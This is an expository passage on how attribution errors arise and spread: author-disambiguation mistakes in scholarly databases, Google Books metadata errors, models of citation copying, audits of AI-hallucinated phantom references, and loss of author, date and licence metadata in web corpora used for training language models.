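Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for research papers, is too large for this kind of manual work. It covers more than 200 million papers and 80 million authors, according to infoDOCKET's *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2025). In *S2AND* (2021), Subramanian, King and colleagues describe a system for assigning papers to authors. According to the project's software page, also titled *S2AND*, Semantic Scholar uses this system.

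The system puts all records with the same surname and first initial into a block. A classifier estimates how likely each pair of records is to have the same author, using evidence such as co-authors, affiliations, paper topics and how many people in the database share the name. The system then merges groups of papers if the average distance between their members is small enough. Using the average makes a single false link less harmful than in simple chaining, and it scored better in tests (0.900 against 0.878).

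These scores use a measure called B³. For each paper, precision is the share of papers in its profile that have the same author, and recall is the share of that author's papers that are in the profile. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$. Across seven collections of papers with known authors, the new system averaged 90%, against 78.4% for the system Semantic Scholar was using. For each test, Subramanian and colleagues excluded the test collection from the training data. The results ranged from 71.0% on a collection of mainly Chinese names to 96.3% on mathematics papers.

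An F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes. Suppose two namesakes have 50 papers each. If a program merges them, precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. If it splits each person into two profiles of 25 papers, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. F1 is 0.67 in both cases, but only the merger credits people with work they did not do. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, recommend measuring the two errors separately and giving priority to avoiding mergers, which are harder to correct than splits.

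OpenAlex sometimes merges several people into one author profile and sometimes splits one person across several. According to OpenAlex's *Disambiguation*, its current model, which replaced an earlier system in July 2023, uses names, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and ORCID iDs to tell authors apart. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications, almost certainly the work of many people. *OpenAlex* (2025) found the papers of the Nobel laureate economist Claudia Goldin split across three profiles, even though OpenAlex's own homepage suggested her name as an example author search.

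In the largest comparison with verified records, *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) compared OpenAlex and a rival database, Dimensions, with the publication lists of 30 institutions, mostly in English-speaking countries. Researchers or their colleagues had confirmed most of the entries, and software had added some from identifiers that researchers had marked as theirs.

| | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
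|---|---|---|
| Attributions that the institution's list confirms | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Researchers with more than one profile | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Profiles with more than 40 institutions, whole database | 137,947 | 4,166 |

Most of the unconfirmed papers in the first row were missing from the institution's records altogether, and some are probably real papers that nobody had entered, so the row doesn't mean that half of OpenAlex's attributions are wrong. Porter did not check a sample to find out how many were real. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions and the software that holds the institutions' lists. Some institutions use Dimensions to find papers for their lists, which could raise Dimensions' score.

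The count of profiles with more than 40 institutions avoids that problem because it does not use the lists. But OpenAlex sometimes gives authors the wrong institutions. *OpenAlex* describes a paper to which the program had added organisations from the funding section and an apparently unrelated South Korean pharmaceutical company. Some of the 137,947 profiles may therefore each belong to a single person whose institutions are listed incorrectly.

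Estimates of splitting also vary widely. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) found several OpenAlex profiles for only 54 of 900 American scholars (6%). It considered only papers in top-quartile journals on which the scholar was the corresponding author, so it would have missed many stray profiles. Porter's figure is also more recent, from the October 2026 release of OpenAlex, after a September clean-up merged many profiles with the same ORCID iD.

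Porter estimates that staff at the 30 institutions would need 15,410 working days to clear the backlog of profile corrections from OpenAlex, or about 514 days per institution, even after a program had removed the least reliable profiles. The total for Dimensions is 10,159 days. These figures depend on unmeasured assumptions, such as five minutes to investigate a doubtful attribution. Researchers can also correct their own profiles, and OpenAlex suggests giving an AI agent a CV and having it make the corrections.

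### Google Books

Google Books combined data from many catalogues with information that programs extracted from scanned pages. In 2009 Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the result a "train wreck". Slashdot's *Google Books As "Train Wreck" For Scholars* quotes some of his examples. Google dated Stephen King's 1983 novel *Christine* to 1899, and a search for "internet" in books dated before 1950 gave 527 hits. Reisz (2011), in *Do you feel lucky?*, adds 325 hits for Woody Allen in books supposedly published before he was born. Google also classified an edition of *Moby Dick* under computers and listed Sigmund Freud as an author of a guide to the internet.

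*Finding and Fixing Errors in Google's Book Catalog*, a post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, says that Nunberg blamed Google's automated extraction. Jon Orwant, who managed the metadata at Google Books, replied in the comments on Nunberg's blog post, as *Google's Book Search* (2009) notes. He attributed many of the errors to outside data suppliers. The 1899 dates, for instance, came from a Brazilian supplier that entered that year when it did not know the real one.

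If the supplier used 1899 as a placeholder, its records were usable as long as everyone knew that. Google's catalogue would have turned the placeholder into a publication date by combining those records with others in which 1899 was a real year. We can't tell from Nunberg's examples how common such errors were, because he looked for absurd results, and a 1928 novel dated 1923 would not have stood out.

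Google offered to correct any errors that people reported. Two years later, Nunberg called the changes "a drop in a greatly enlarged ocean", as infoDOCKET's *Metadata* (2011) reports. Correcting records one at a time could not keep up with the growing catalogue, and it did not fix the process that produced the errors.

Even a correct authority record keeps names apart only in systems that use it. The catalogue has the heading "Williamson, David, 1966-", but the book's title page may have only "David Williamson". Someone who copies a passage to a website will usually copy the name as printed, without the birth year or a link to the authority record. A program that later collects the page has to work out from the surrounding text which David Williamson wrote the passage, even though a cataloguer has already identified him.

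## Citation-copying studies: how one mistake becomes many

Scientists who copy a reference from another paper's bibliography also copy any mistakes in it. If dozens of papers give the same wrong page number, most of their authors probably copied it from another paper. In the early 2000s, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, used repeated errors like these to estimate how common copying was.

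### Misprints in the citations of one paper

In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. A citation database listed about 4,300 of them, and 196 had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

Let $T = 196$ be the number of misprinted citations and $D = 45$ the number of distinct misprints. At least $T - D = 151$ citers repeated a misprint that someone else had already made, so they presumably copied it. If the other 45 all worked from the original, the share of citers who did so is

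$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23.$$

People also make typing errors while copying, so probably not everyone who made a new misprint had the original in front of them. In *An introduction to the theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury reach the same number without assuming that they did. Other papers repeated each new misprint an average of $151/45 \approx 3.4$ times, including copies of copies. People who copy a reference don't know whether it is correct, so a correct reference should produce about as many copies as a misprinted one. Each reference taken from the original therefore leads to about 3.4 copied ones, and the share taken from the original is $1/(1 + 3.4) \approx 0.23$.

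### The copying model

Simkin and Roychowdhury then built a model of how misprints spread. Each new citer finds the paper through a randomly chosen earlier citation. With probability $R$ the citer takes the details from the original, and with probability $1-R$ copies them from the earlier citation. Either way, the citer makes a new misprint with probability $M$. When the paper has $N$ citations, of which $T$ have misprints, the expected number of misprints grows at the rate

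$$\frac{dT}{dN} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\frac{T}{N}.$$

The first term covers new misprints, and the second covers old ones that someone copies exactly. If the share of misprinted citations has settled at a constant level, $dT/dN$ equals $T/N$, which gives

$$\frac{T}{N} = \frac{M}{R + M - MR}.$$

The expected number of distinct misprints is $NM$, so $M$ is about $D/N = 45/4300 \approx 0.01$. Solving for $R$ gives

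$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N-T}{N-D} = \frac{45}{196} \times \frac{4104}{4255} \approx 0.22.$$

But the share takes a long time to settle, because the first citers have few misprints to copy. If the first reference was correct, so that $T = 0$ when $N = 1$, the solution is

$$\frac{T}{N} = \frac{M}{x}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N^{x}}\right), \qquad x = R + M - MR.$$

With the observed numbers, this gives $R \approx 0.17$. The widely repeated claim that only about 20% of citers read the original comes from the three estimates.

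The model also explains why a few misprints are much more common than the rest. A misprint in ten papers is ten times as likely to be copied next as a misprint in one paper. This produces a version of Zipf's law, in which the misprint at rank $r$ appears about $1/r^{\alpha}$ times as often as the most common one, with $\alpha = (1-R)(1-M)$. For $R = 0.2$, $\alpha$ is about 0.8.

The real misprints follow a curve of this kind, but its steepness gives a poor estimate of $R$. The best fit for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper has $\alpha = 1.05$, which would make $R$ negative. The curve therefore supports the idea that people copy citations, but it doesn't show how many do.

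In the model, the most common misprint gets ahead by appearing early and by luck. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that copying could make papers famous in the same way. They simulated scientists who pick three papers at random, cite them, and also copy about a quarter of those papers' references. About 40 out of 24,000 simulated papers collected more than 500 citations. Among roughly 24,000 real papers in the journal *Physical Review D*, 44 had at least 500. The match shows that a version of a reference can become dominant without being any better than the others, though it doesn't prove that quality is irrelevant, since a model that included quality might fit equally well. A language model that learns from all the copies will tend to give the dominant version a higher probability.

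### Results for other papers

In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, Simkin and Roychowdhury repeated the analysis for twelve well-known physics papers, including the first. They also simulated the model a million times for each of several values of $R$ to find which values reproduced the observed number of misprints. The table gives the lowest and highest results and two in between.

| Cited paper | Citations | Misprinted | Distinct misprints | $R$ from $D/T$ | $R$ from simulations |
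|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1974 | 2,578 | 263 | 32 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Kosterlitz and Thouless, 1973 | 4,301 | 196 | 45 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Bak and Tang, 1989 | 397 | 61 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Feigenbaum, 1978 | 1,639 | 36 | 21 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| All twelve | 17,879 | 914 | 248 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The last simulation figure assumes that $R$ is the same for every paper. On that assumption, there is a 95% probability that $R$ is below 0.34, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that scientists copy 70–90% of their citations. The estimates for individual papers vary a lot, but about as much as chance would produce if $R$ were 0.2 for all of them. Most of the papers have only 20 to 60 misprints, so the data could also fit moderate real differences in $R$ between papers.

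### Does copying mean not reading?

Many people objected that an author can read a paper and still copy the reference to it. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they can't rule this out. They count as a reader anyone who took the details from a trusted source, such as the original or a good database, and argue that someone who has the original has little reason to copy the details from elsewhere. The argument was stronger when people typed their bibliographies by hand. The 20% is best understood as the share of citers who took the reference from a reliable source, which is what matters for the spread of errors, whether or not they read the paper.

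The 20% figure also leaves out people who found the paper directly rather than through a bibliography. Including them barely changes the figure for a famous paper but raises it for an obscure one. Simkin and Roychowdhury calculate that when a paper has ten citations, about four of the ten citers have used the original. They put the average across the literature at about 33%.

People can also make the same misprint independently. About two thirds of the distinct misprints were simple slips, such as one wrong digit or two digits in the wrong order. But there are more than 50 ways to make such a slip in a typical reference. If all were equally likely, each would account for about 4 of the 196 misprints. The most common misprint appeared 78 times. For that to be a coincidence, about 40% of the people who made a mistake would have had to make the same one independently.

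Some of the repeats came from authors who reused their own bibliographies. Counting each author's repeats of a misprint once lowers the number of misprints for the Kosterlitz-Thouless paper from 196 to 157 and raises the simple estimate from 23% to 29%. The database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the citing papers and found that 16 were correct there.

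Earlier studies of copied errors gave very different figures. Broadus (1983) examined 148 papers that cited both a famous book and an article whose title the book misstated, and found the same wrong title in 34 of them (23%). This is a minimum for copying, because copies of a correct title can't be detected. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) traced a passage by the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had quoted with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, six had all three. This suggests that authors copy quotations as readily as page numbers, but seven papers are too few for a reliable rate.

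### A phantom reference from a template

An error can also spread from a single source to hundreds of people who never see each other's work. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traces one example. Kroonenberg, a retired statistician in Leiden, came across it in a journal's instructions for authors, which included a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton in 2000, in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications*.

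Kroonenberg had worked with a John van de Geer and wanted to read the article, but could not find it. A journal with nearly the same name existed, but it started in 2002, and the reference was to volume 163, dated 2000. The publisher, Elsevier, had made up the reference to show authors how to format theirs. In October 2017, the citation index Web of Science listed 398 papers that cited it.

Nearly 90% of the papers citing the phantom reference were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those had appeared in Procedia, an Elsevier series. Harzing looked at the most-cited papers and noticed that the phantom reference was often first or last in the bibliography, then found the explanation on a conference website. Authors had to write their papers in a template that already contained a title, headings and sample references, including this one. Some authors kept it as a model while typing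 their own references and forgot to delete it. A few also left in the sample references for a book and a book chapter.

Procedia had published nearly 85,000 papers, so fewer than 0.5% contained the mistake. Harzing could not fully explain about 40 citations in established journals. In eight of the twelve papers she could open, the phantom reference appeared to support a claim on an unrelated subject. She suspected that the journals' use of numbered references partly caused these mismatches. An extra item in the bibliography can shift the numbers, so that the citation for a claim about semiconductors points to an article about writing.

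In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, errors pass from one citer to the next, whereas most of these authors seem to have copied from the template. The number of copies doesn't show which pattern produced them, but the difference affects how the error can be stopped. An error that spreads between bibliographies has no single source to correct, while deleting the sample from the template would prevent most new copies. Elsevier instead changed the year in its sample to 2010, and by the time of Harzing's search a few papers seem to have cited the new version.

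### "Education governance and datafication"

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, was checking a manuscript for a journal he helps edit when he found a citation to an article under his name that he had never written. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) gives the reference as "Education governance and datafication", dated 2021, in the *European Educational Research Journal*. When he searched for the title, he found a second version, dated 2022, in *Education and Information Technologies*, with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Neither article exists, although Williamson has published in the first journal, has written with Piattoeva and works on both subjects in the title.

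Tay (2025) reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar had an entry for the phantom article, with 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Tay, a librarian, takes this as a sign that a person may have created the reference, perhaps by merging two real papers. He also warns that the citing papers were so poor that their dates may be wrong.

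Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* reports a study which found that this phantom reference predictably recombines real authors, journals, dates and keywords. That weakens the reasoning Simkin and Roychowdhury used for misprints. They could treat a repeated misprint as a copy because two people would rarely make the same slip by chance. But two people who ask the same chatbot for articles on data in education policy may well get the same non-existent title, because the model is likely to put those words together after Williamson's name.

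The differences between the versions fit this explanation. Someone who copies a reference usually keeps the journal and page numbers, perhaps with a wrong digit, whereas the two versions Williamson found share a title and little else. A model could produce such variation by inventing the reference anew each time, or by finding the title online and filling in the rest. The 43 citations are therefore probably a mixture of copies and separate inventions, and nobody has established how many there are of each.

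### How Google Scholar makes a phantom look real

Citation indexes extract the references from the papers they collect and try to match each one to a work they already hold. A work's citation count is the number of references matched to it. When Google Scholar can't match a reference, it may create a new entry for the supposed work, labelled "[CITATION]" before the title. Tay suspects it does this only after several papers have cited the work, but Google has not published its rule.

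A citation-only entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, because Google Scholar has never found the work itself. All its details come from other people's bibliographies. It still has a title, authors, a year and a growing citation count, so it looks much like the entry for an old book that nobody has scanned. Many such entries are for real works, including some of Tay's blog posts, which scholars have cited but Google Scholar doesn't index.

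The entry can then attract more citations. A researcher who doubts a reference looks it up, finds an entry with 43 citations and concludes that the article exists. Tay adds that the details can reach library search systems and reference managers, where the label may be missing. The rival indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a work they hold, which prevents this problem.

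An index that matches references too loosely can make the opposite mistake and credit a phantom reference to a real work with a similar title. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the cited title, which resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. This kind of error inflates the real work's citation count without creating a suspicious entry in the index.

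### Counting phantom references in 2026

Two large audits from 2026 tried to measure how many phantom references have entered the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

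Their program searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic references, such as websites, and the program searched again with cleaner titles. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the 1.54% that still had no match.

Many of the references that still had no match were to real works whose titles were misspelt or whose journals no index covers. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the unmatched rate before language models were in wide use and subtracted it from the later rate, rather than trying to identify individual phantom references. Suppose 1.0% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025. The estimated rate of phantom references for 2025 would be 0.4%.

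By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. This corresponds to 146,932 phantom references across the four collections in 2025. That total is less precise than it looks, because the data end in August and the researchers assumed that the trend continued until December.

Subtracting the earlier rate removes mistakes that the program makes at a constant rate, but not the effect of a change in what people cite. If authors had started to cite more obscure reports after 2022, these would count as phantom references too. But the excess was larger in fields where more abstracts showed signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44 across arXiv subfields), and the same was true of individual papers, which makes language models the most likely main cause.

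The audit may also miss the phantom references that people copy most. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited a work with that title. Williamson's non-existent article, with its 43 citations, might well have passed this test. The researchers did find that some references led to no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

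Editors and reviewers removed few of the errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the phantom references remained. arXiv moderators rejected a disproportionate number of manuscripts with phantom references, but an estimated 78.8% of such references still got through. Most of the affected papers contained only a few phantom references among many real ones, which makes them easy to overlook.

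Phantom references also give credit to the wrong people. Their listed authors were 22.2% less likely to match a publication profile than those in real references, so some of the names are probably invented too. Those who did match a profile had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Profiles that merge several people's work may account for part of this gap, since an invented "J. Wang" could easily match one. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent such matches by requiring the citing paper to be close in topic to the author's other work. The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors, though the evidence for this is weaker.

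Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, looked for individual phantom references in 2.5 million papers that PubMed Central had made available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references, 97.1 million had a PubMed number, which identifies a biomedical article. A program compared each of these references with the article that had its number. Filters and a language model then removed harmless discrepancies, such as shortened titles. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and counted a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

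This left 4,046 phantom references in 2,810 papers. About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one in 2023, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 results and found that the program was right 91% of the time when it identified a phantom reference. They did not measure how many it missed. According to the letter, possible causes include careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers), but the audit can't distinguish between them.

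Most of these references are still available for other people to copy. Publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers by February, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told the site that 91% of the papers had only one or two phantom references, and that many of these were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not checked an AI tool's output. But in one paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

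### Why the audits disagree

The two audits found very different rates for the same archive. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 phantom references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 0.013% of references, since they checked about 39 per paper. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central in August 2025 is 0.27%, about twenty times as high.

The main reason is probably the PubMed number. A work that doesn't exist has no number of its own, so Topaz and colleagues could find a phantom reference only if it carried the number of some other article. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers or the archive had attached many of these numbers through faulty matching. If so, the audit would miss most phantom references that the matching hadn't given a number. Zhao and colleagues needed only a title, so they could count these references, but their excess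 may also include real works that are hard to find.

Mistakes in checking can also distort the results. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported that 17.0% of 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI were phantoms. İlter's program extracted the references from PDF files and looked up their identifiers or titles. It classified a reference as a phantom if the closest title it found was less than 50% similar.

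The breakdown of the 939 supposed phantoms gives reason for doubt. For 737 of them, the program had found a partly similar title, and İlter attributed the mismatch to text garbled during PDF extraction. Another 154 had identifiers that did not resolve, but the extraction had truncated at least 33 of these. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, had nothing similar in the databases. Even so, İlter called 17% a probable lower bound, because the program had failed to classify a further 32.3% of the references, some of which might also be phantoms.

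İlter has since retitled the study *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, and the breakdown suggests that most of the 17% were detector errors. Counting only the 48 references with nothing similar in the databases would reduce the rate to about a twentieth of that.

Other programs also flag many real references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references: 71 sound ones and 33 with problems such as a wrong title or a non-existent work. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 of the 33 with problems.

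False alarms do the most damage when phantom references are rare. Suppose 400 out of 100,000 references are phantoms, and a program performs as RefChecker did in this test. It would catch about 388 of the phantoms but also flag about 50,500 real references, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be correct. This calculation is pessimistic because the test was small and many of its references came from one document full of errors.

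Results also depend on what counts as an error. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own tool, RefChecker, on papers from four computer science conferences. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or the author list was largely wrong, ignored wrong years and venues, and searched the web to check doubtful cases. By these rules, the rate was usually below 1% of references. But conference papers have long bibliographies, and about 1 in 20 of the 2025 papers at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two likely phantom references.

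Checking references by hand gives more reliable results but covers fewer papers. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, initially flagged 464 references as suspicious but confirmed only 30 as phantoms, in 14 papers. The researchers classified cautiously, so some of the other 434 may also be phantoms. The audits agree more on the trend than on the rate. Both large audits found a steep rise from 2024 onwards, which an unchanged checking method is unlikely to produce by itself.

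### From bibliographies to models

Zhao and colleagues warn that developers often train language models on the same open-access papers, so future models could learn today's phantom references. Neither their audit nor the others tested this. The evidence shows that people copy references without checking them and that phantom references get into papers and indexes, where models can encounter them, but not that any model learned a particular error from a bibliography.

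Tay doubts that chatbots often pick up phantom references from their training data, because such references make up a tiny part of it. But he saw one reach a chatbot through web search. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find Williamson's non-existent article, its response firmly stated that the article was real and pointed to a page from another journal, which only cited the article. A paid version sometimes found a social media post that exposed the article as a phantom, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

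Tay suggests testing whether models reproduce phantom references that are known to be old. "The art of writing a scientific article" would be a good candidate, since hundreds of papers cited it before chatbots existed. A researcher could turn off web search, give a model the title and ask for the authors. A model might guess a common surname, but it would be very unlikely to produce "Hanraads" unless the name was in its training data. Even then, it could have learned the name from Elsevier's instructions or from news reports about the phantom reference, rather than from the papers that cited it. Williamson's article would be much less useful, because a model that had never seen the title could easily invent it.

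## Audits of web corpora: what source information survives scraping

A model can learn a wrong attribution from a web page only if the name is still with the text when training starts. The name is often lost before then, because the programs that prepare web pages for training extract the main text, and many pages put the author, date and publisher outside it.

### One news page

Suppose the website of a local newspaper, the Courier, has a story about a new bridge. The lines "By Maria Lopez" and "14 March 2019" appear under the headline. Ten paragraphs follow, then the sentence "Maria Lopez covers transport for the Courier" and two reader comments.

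The documentation of Trafilatura, a free text-extraction program, lists Hugging Face, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI among its users. Its source code shows that by default the program returns only text, without extracting the author or date. Lopez's byline survives only if the program classifies it as main text. The program also includes readers' comments by default. They follow the article after a line break, so little in the output indicates where Lopez's article ends and the comments begin.

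If a developer turns on metadata, the program writes a header above the text with whichever of the title, author, URL, site name, date and licence it can find. An optional filter discards pages that lack a date, title or URL, but keeps those that lack only an author.

The builders of C4, a corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, used cruder rules. They deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*). These rules would delete the headline, byline and date from the story about the bridge, but keep the sentence about Lopez's job.

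On quotation pages, the same rules removed many attributions from C4, both correct and incorrect, because they were written as labels. The rules kept "Only the dead have seen the end of war." because it is a complete sentence, but deleted "Plato" on the line below. If the name followed the quotation on the same line, the line didn't end with a full stop, so the rules deleted both. They kept attributions that were part of a sentence, such as a blogger's "Plato said that only the dead have seen the end of war."

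### How often tools find the right author and date

Even when developers ask extraction tools for a page's author, the tools often fail to identify it correctly. In *Author Unknown* (2024), Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues tested five extraction packages on 754 news articles from early 2023 in ten languages. Human annotators had marked the authors on each page. One score, from 0 to 1, measured the longest sequence of characters that a tool's answer shared with the correct name, so "By Maria Lopez" would get most of the credit if the correct name was "Maria Lopez".

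Trafilatura had the best average in English, at 0.48. The best in any language was 0.66, for the package Go-readability in Spanish, and the best in Hindi was only 0.15. Newspaper3k, which had not had a release since 2018, scored 0.31 in English and 0.08 in Greek.

These figures probably understate the tools' accuracy. Many articles had no byline (the 100 Hindi articles had 41 authors between them), and the score seems to give no credit for correctly returning no author. Hatwar and colleagues also counted the edits needed to turn each answer into the right name. By that measure, the best tool for Hindi was a simple baseline whose answers never overlapped with the right names. It presumably scored well by leaving the field blank.

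Dates are easier. htmldate's *Evaluation*, last run in June 2026, compares six packages on 1,000 pages, most of them German. The published precision and recall imply these counts for four of the packages:

| Package | Right date | Wrong date | No date |
|---|---|---|---|
| htmldate, extensive mode | 903 | 91 | 6 |
| htmldate, fast mode | 861 | 71 | 68 |
| newspaper4k | 680 | 66 | 254 |
| news-please | 680 | 125 | 195 |
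| goose3 | 545 | 41 | 414 |

In its extensive mode, htmldate almost always produces a date, but it is wrong on more than twice as many pages as goose3. Someone who mainly wants to keep a model from learning wrong dates might prefer goose3, which leaves more pages undated. The developers of htmldate ran this comparison and included only pages with a clear date, so all the packages would presumably do worse on ordinary pages. They also had to correct some of the publication dates in their answer key before the latest run.

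Liu and Srikanth (2026), in *PACE*, measured how accurately tools extract both text and metadata. On 71 news pages, Trafilatura recovered the article text accurately, with an F1 score of 0.954. On about 96 pages from 21 sites, it got only 57.4% of the metadata right across titles, authors, dates, site names and several other fields. Rules that a language model generated for each publisher got 75.5% right, but that figure comes from the rules' developers, who work at the company ProRata.ai. Both percentages are rough because the developers treated the metadata GPT-5.4 extracted from each page as correct, without using human labels.

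### What the corpora keep

C4 contains about 365 million documents. Dodge and colleagues tried to document where they came from, but could seldom report on authors because crawled text often has no information about them, so they relied on the pages' addresses. Google's patent search supplied more text than any other site. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and Google uses machine translation for patents that have no English text. Some of these documents therefore attribute machine-translated wording to an inventor.

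Dodge and colleagues estimated when C4's pages were written by looking up when the Internet Archive, which saves copies of websites, had first recorded each address. In a sample of a million addresses, 92% seemed to date from 2011 to 2019. But the Archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes saves a page many months after publication. *It's All About The Cards* (2021), a study of archived news pages, points out that a 2004 article captured in 2014 has the page code that the publisher was using in 2014, so its metadata may be ten years newer than its text.

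*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports similar statistics for several corpora. The statistics cover the pages' domains, dates, locations and languages, but not their authors.

Corpora usually store fields such as a page's address or date beside the text, so a model doesn't get them unless someone writes them into the document. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text. They put the title and author at the start of news articles, but they removed the standard header from books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. That header normally gives the title and author, though the book's title page may still follow it.

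Hatwar and colleagues warn that including bylines in a large searchable corpus could help people harass journalists who write about contested subjects.

### Wrong licences

Corpus builders also depend on labels that other people have attached to texts, and licences are the best-documented case. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets that developers use to train models further on examples of good answers. The researchers traced each dataset's licence by hand, then compared it with the one listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, where people share or look up datasets.

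The sites listed no licence for 69–72% of the datasets, whereas Mahari and colleagues failed to find one for only 31%. They also report that the listed terms were too permissive for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code. These rates include many datasets for which the site simply had no licence. It is worse to list a dataset as open to commercial use when its licence forbids that. The audit identified 432 datasets with such a restriction, which the sites listed as follows:

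| Site | Open to commercial use | No licence | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 58 | 374 | 0 |
| Hugging Face | 122 | 217 | 93 |
| Papers with Code | 7 | 256 | 169 |

Hugging Face had a seriously wrong licence label for 28% of the restricted datasets, compared with 13% for GitHub and 2% for Papers with Code. Contributors had often mistaken the licence for a project's code for one that covered its data. The number of restricted datasets depends partly on Mahari and colleagues' disputed choice to treat OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence.

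The audit also found that the record of original sources is lost when people combine datasets into larger ones and cite only the collection. Volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand to recover the sources.

Kandpal and colleagues describe a problem they call licence laundering, in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. The label then misstates who controls the work, and a program that reads it cannot detect the error. They excluded whole sources for this reason, including OpenAlex and a large collection of YouTube transcripts. They then hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that published their own material.

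For ordinary websites, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons marker. Such a marker may cover only one photograph on the page, so they checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept the 537 on which everything had a suitable licence. Nearly half failed, which shows that the marker is unreliable. The failure rate for domains isn't an error rate for pages, because a domain with thousands of correctly labelled pages could fail because of a few others.

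*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a more careful search for licences, which records whether each one was in the page's head, body or footer. A licence link in the footer is more likely to apply to the whole page than one under a picture. It is unclear how much this helps. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a search like the Common Pile's and reported that a study of the search's accuracy was still under way.

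### Old copies and "Dated Data"

A news agency's story may appear on dozens of sites. One prints the reporter's name, another credits "Staff", and a third has no byline. Sites that scrape other people's articles add more versions, at addresses unrelated to the author. Deduplication may keep any of these, because it compares the texts and doesn't check which byline is right. None of these audits counts how often copies of the same article credit different authors.

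Copies of Wikipedia are easier to study because Wikipedia keeps dated versions of its pages. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) used those versions to trace a dating problem from the training data into the model. Developers usually state a cutoff, the date when they stopped collecting data. The paper compared this with the effective cutoff, its term for the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best.

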